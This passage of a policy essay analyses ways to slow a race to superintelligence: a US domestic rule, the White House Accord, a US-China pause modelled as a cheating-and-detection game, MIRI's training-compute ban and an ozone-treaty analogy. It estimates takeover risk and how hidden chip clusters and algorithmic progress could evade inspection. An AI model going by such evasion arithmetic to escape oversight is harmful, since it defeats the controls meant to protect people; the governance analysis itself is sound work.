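A careful company can't restrain its domestic rivals, which are only weeks or months behind it, but a national law can. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could impose a slowdown on its companies today with almost no preparation, although some versions might need approval from Congress. A rule on compute shares would treat every frontier company alike, whereas a cap on risk would give officials more room to punish a company they disliked, because it relies on assessors' judgment.

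The obvious objection to a domestic scheme is that China would win. The project replies that China might follow suit, because it also wants AI development to be safe. If it doesn't, running the domestic scheme would give negotiators experience that helps them set up an international one when conditions change. If China never joins, the United States can use up part of its lead and speed up again when Chinese dominance looks imminent.

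The last of these replies depends least on Chinese goodwill, but it requires the government to know how close China is and to lift the restriction in time. If China can catch up in six months, a government that plans for twelve will lift it too late.

A domestic rule ends the race among American companies but not the race with China, and that remaining race also limits how strict the rule can be. If three American companies kept to the 0.06% research share of Gan's best common rule, a foreign follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. The lowest share that keeps them ahead to the end is 0.85%. With ordinary safety research, that share leaves a global risk of 72%, compared with 80% if both countries race. A moderate slowdown or a year's pause lowers the risk further, but neither comes close to the 6% risk under the common rule with no foreign rival.

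### Slowing the followers

A government can gain more time by slowing the developers that it cannot bind. Gan tests three ways of doing so, using first-arrival closure:

| Change to the follower | Months to catch a halted leader | Global risk if the leader pauses for 12 months | Global risk if the leader pauses for as long as it can keep its lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 29% | 29% |
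| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 28% | 24% |
| Its own research is a quarter slower | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| It copies at half the rate | 14.9 | 25% | 18% |

The first two changes represent limits on hardware, such as export controls on AI chips. The last represents better security and measures against distillation. It adds 2.9 months, about twice as much as either of the others, because copying accounts for about four fifths of the follower's progress at the start.

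The comparison is not quite fair to export controls, since halving all copying is a much bigger change than slowing research by a quarter. Gan also gives a rule for comparing small cuts of equal size. Cutting the follower's own research by 10% lengthens the catch-up time by about a tenth of the raw lead, while cutting diffusion by 10% lengthens it by about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. If the catch-up time is twelve months and the raw lead is six, each cut adds about 0.6 months. With the same catch-up time and a raw lead of eight months, the research cut adds about 0.8 months and the diffusion cut about 0.4. With a raw lead of four months, those figures are reversed. Current estimates of the American lead range from four to eight months, which is too wide a range to show which policy is better.

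Cutting a follower's compute also slows its research by a smaller proportion than the cut. Under Gan's square-root rule, a follower must lose 19% of its compute before its research slows by 10%, and 44% before it slows by 25%. Export controls become more valuable after the follower has caught up, when its progress depends on its own research. They would therefore matter most if the leader stopped for several years or permanently.

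Gan does not discuss the cost or feasibility of these measures. Security has the clear advantage that companies can improve it without any foreign government's consent. Companies should still publish what they learn about safety, because a pause is worth more if followers use the results.

### Many signatories and no speed limit

President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Five of the companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, make up most of the leading American developers. The sixth, Nvidia, supplies most of the world's AI chips.

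According to Gan's description of its text, the accord asks each company to set up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what the company's models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The second is an internal team that makes sure those controls work. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and the fourth is an independent board committee that oversees the results. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards.

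The signatories say they are "committed to doing this" and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. It contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

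Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each company still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord could still lower the risk by getting companies to do more safety research. Suppose the audits led all three companies in Gan's model to raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%. Gan's equations imply that the risk would fall from 75% to about 46% if the companies kept their current speed. But they would respond by putting the other 75% of their compute into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

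Real companies would probably not go so far, since they would have nothing left to serve customers with. The companies in Gan's model earn nothing from customers until the takeoff period ends, so the model overstates how freely companies can speed up. The conclusion probably still holds, because the gap between 54% and 4% is so large.

The accord has wide coverage but does not restrict speed at all. Coverage and strictness can vary separately. In the same model, limiting all three companies to a 10% research share leaves a 52% risk, slightly less than the 57% that remains if one company almost stops and the others race. A rule that requires every company to do only what it would have done anyway leaves the risk at 75%, however many sign. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of an agreement unless one also knows how much it changes their behavior.

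The accord may still make a stricter rule easier to adopt. A speed limit needs people inside each company who can check compliance, and outside auditors could do this. For now, rivals would learn little from the audits, because the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

Companies that want to go further by themselves also face competition law. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the signatories' regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to slow their research would raise more. A statute that set the limit would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with one another.

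### A deal between the United States and China

Plan A, the most ambitious plan in *AI 2040*, binds both the leader and its nearest follower. In Gan's summary of the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

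Unlike a national law, a deal between the two governments means that neither country loses ground by waiting, so the pause can last for years. But such a deal takes longer to arrange. The AI Futures Project points out that the American government can appoint auditors for its own companies, whereas the two governments would have to agree on auditors they both trust. If they had to pause suddenly without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, because neither could tell what the other's chips were doing. To avoid this, the project proposes altering data centres in advance so that their chips could run existing models but not train new ones.

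Plan A also makes all AI research public, which helps inspectors and discourages capability research. The project is warier of this in a US-only slowdown, because China would receive the results without giving anything in return. A two-country deal has the same problem to a lesser degree, because developers in other countries could use the published research to catch up with both.

### How long the deal could last

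Gan asks how long two countries would keep to a pause if each could secretly resume development. In Gan's main example, the outcomes have these values for each country, before it pays for monitoring:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
| --- | --- |
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

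Both countries prefer a shared pause to a race, but each would do best by cheating successfully. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts AI development and the race resumes.

Let m be the average number of discoveries per month that monitoring would produce if a country cheated, and let w be the response window, the number of months in which a discovery still comes early enough to matter. Cheating then goes undiscovered with probability e^(−mw). A country does at least as well by complying if:

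2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

This holds when mw is at least 0.383, which corresponds to a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even when detection is far from certain, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time at this level of monitoring.

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff, by 27m in the example, and a country will accept a reduction of no more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, and the response window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

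The window shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply perfectly. Both keep adding chips, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. Catching up would take 12 months if it started cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months after two. The window falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Gan calls this the agreement's clock.

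The date moves a great deal with the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
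| Both countries do the same safety research, under inspection | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement lasts almost its full term. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and by month 31.8 a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the restart. Matching safety research also helps, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries and makes cheating less tempting.

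An agreement is harder to start when the follower has as much compute as the leader. Such a follower, starting six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for an agreement to start at the original cost of monitoring. At half that cost it could start, because a window of about 3.4 months would be enough. This gives the United States a reason to keep its lead in compute even if it hopes for a deal. But weakening the follower may reduce what it gains by cooperating. If the leader would win 60% of the control in a race, instead of half, the follower is more tempted to cheat and the agreement lasts only 2.9 months.

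These dates are not forecasts for Plan A. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and a five-year pause in the late 2030s would begin with different AI systems and perhaps different rivals. The example also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by temporarily overtaking a frozen leader. In the same model, the leader would still finish the takeoff period first after its planned restart, so the follower has much less to gain by cheating if only finishing first matters.

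The dates also depend on how dangerous a race would be. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% risk for a race, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race has become survivable enough for the follower to believe the leader would restart it, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

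The dates are less robust than the mechanism, which is that a country that cheats later has more compute. If the two countries also stopped adding chips, a country that cheated late would have no more compute than one that cheated early, and the window would stay at 12 months or longer. Plan A's five-year pause looks much more durable with either a limit on new compute or very cheap monitoring than with neither.

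### Almost every country

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, want an agreement that could last for decades. They say a halt must extend to all countries, because any country left out would carry on towards superintelligence. But their plan starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the only initial members of its executive council.

The agreement bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly fewer than some near-frontier models used in 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. To enforce this, members find existing AI chips and track new ones. They also put under inspection every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. People can keep using existing AI models.

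Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to persuade nearly all other states to join. Members would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reluctant states might face economic sanctions. The coalition would refuse to export AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries that stay outside. If one of these countries worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. Scher and colleagues believe that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the two powers could either bring in the remaining developers or suppress their work enough that it posed no threat.

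The argument depends on control of the chip supply as well as on membership. The United States and China together hold most of the world's AI compute, and most of the rest uses chips from the same few suppliers. A restriction can therefore cover far more than its member countries, because developers whose governments never signed may be unable to buy enough chips to break the limit.

Coverage would not be complete. Countries outside the coalition and secret state projects inside it would remain a concern, and Scher and colleagues admit that they can't predict how well enforcement would work. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after joining and leaving. An agreement meant to stop even one superintelligence would fail if it had a similar record.

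### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Large data centres are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of electricity. Smaller ones are easier to hide, and a fairly small stock of hidden chips could be enough for a banned training run. At the speeds the draft agreement assumes, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would take little more than a day, and in four months it could complete a run a hundred times larger.

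Better algorithms make the same chips more dangerous every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, would match what a banned run could have achieved when the agreement began after only about four years:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until an unmonitored run matches a run at the original ban |
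| --- | --- |
| Threefold (the historical trend) | 4.2 |
| 1.7-fold (half the trend) | 8.4 |
| 1.2-fold | 25 |

A match would not be a catastrophe in itself, because the ban is deliberately set below the level its designers consider dangerous. But the margin keeps shrinking, and a hidden cluster that posed little threat in the first year could pose a serious one in the fifth without adding any chips. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation on its own.

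Freezing the number of chips would therefore stop Gan's clock only if algorithms also stopped improving. This is why the agreement also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable, while allowing work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Plan A, by contrast, makes research public. Openness may be easier to verify than a ban, but it gives hidden projects new ideas that an effective ban would keep from them.

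Scher and colleagues think a ban could work partly because few people have the skills for this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Members could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This reasoning has weakened since 2025, because AI systems do a growing share of the research, so a secret project needs fewer experts. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and want to stop before AI can automate much of its own development. After that point, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive inspection.

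A coalition with most of the world's compute could probably hold back the remaining developers for some years. Its power to do so would decline unless it also slowed research or brought the remaining chips under inspection.

### Trade limits and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, grew from partial to complete membership. To take effect, it needed ratification by only eleven countries, provided that they accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined.

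Trade limits helped bring countries in. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members and, later, stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. When few countries had joined, a country lost little by staying out. As the large markets joined, outsiders lost both customers and suppliers, and each new member increased what the next country would lose by staying out. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make it worthwhile for countries to join and comply. Another such term was a fund that paid developing countries for the cost of switching. Industry also found affordable substitutes, so nobody can say how much the threat of lost trade achieved alone.

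AI chips could play a similar part, and a stronger one in that hardly any country can make advanced chips, whereas a country outside the ozone treaty could still make CFCs in its own factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. Refusing to sell chips would limit what an outsider could build, even if the outsider never joined. The founding members would need to include these suppliers or secure their cooperation. The draft agreement suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

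The comparison is weaker on what countries would give up. Substitutes for CFCs cooled food about as well, whereas nothing replaces the economic and military advantages that governments expect from more capable AI. A long embargo would also encourage outsiders to build their own chip industries, as American export controls have encouraged China to do. And an embargo wouldn't remove the chips a country already owns.

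Near-complete coverage is also worth less for AI than it was for ozone. Damage to the ozone layer adds up, so a treaty that stops 98% of emissions prevents nearly all of the harm. In 2018 scientists reported, from measurements of the air, that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again, and the ozone layer's recovery was only slightly delayed. A secret training run would leave no such trace, and if it produced a superintelligence that nobody could control, inspectors might have no chance to correct the mistake.
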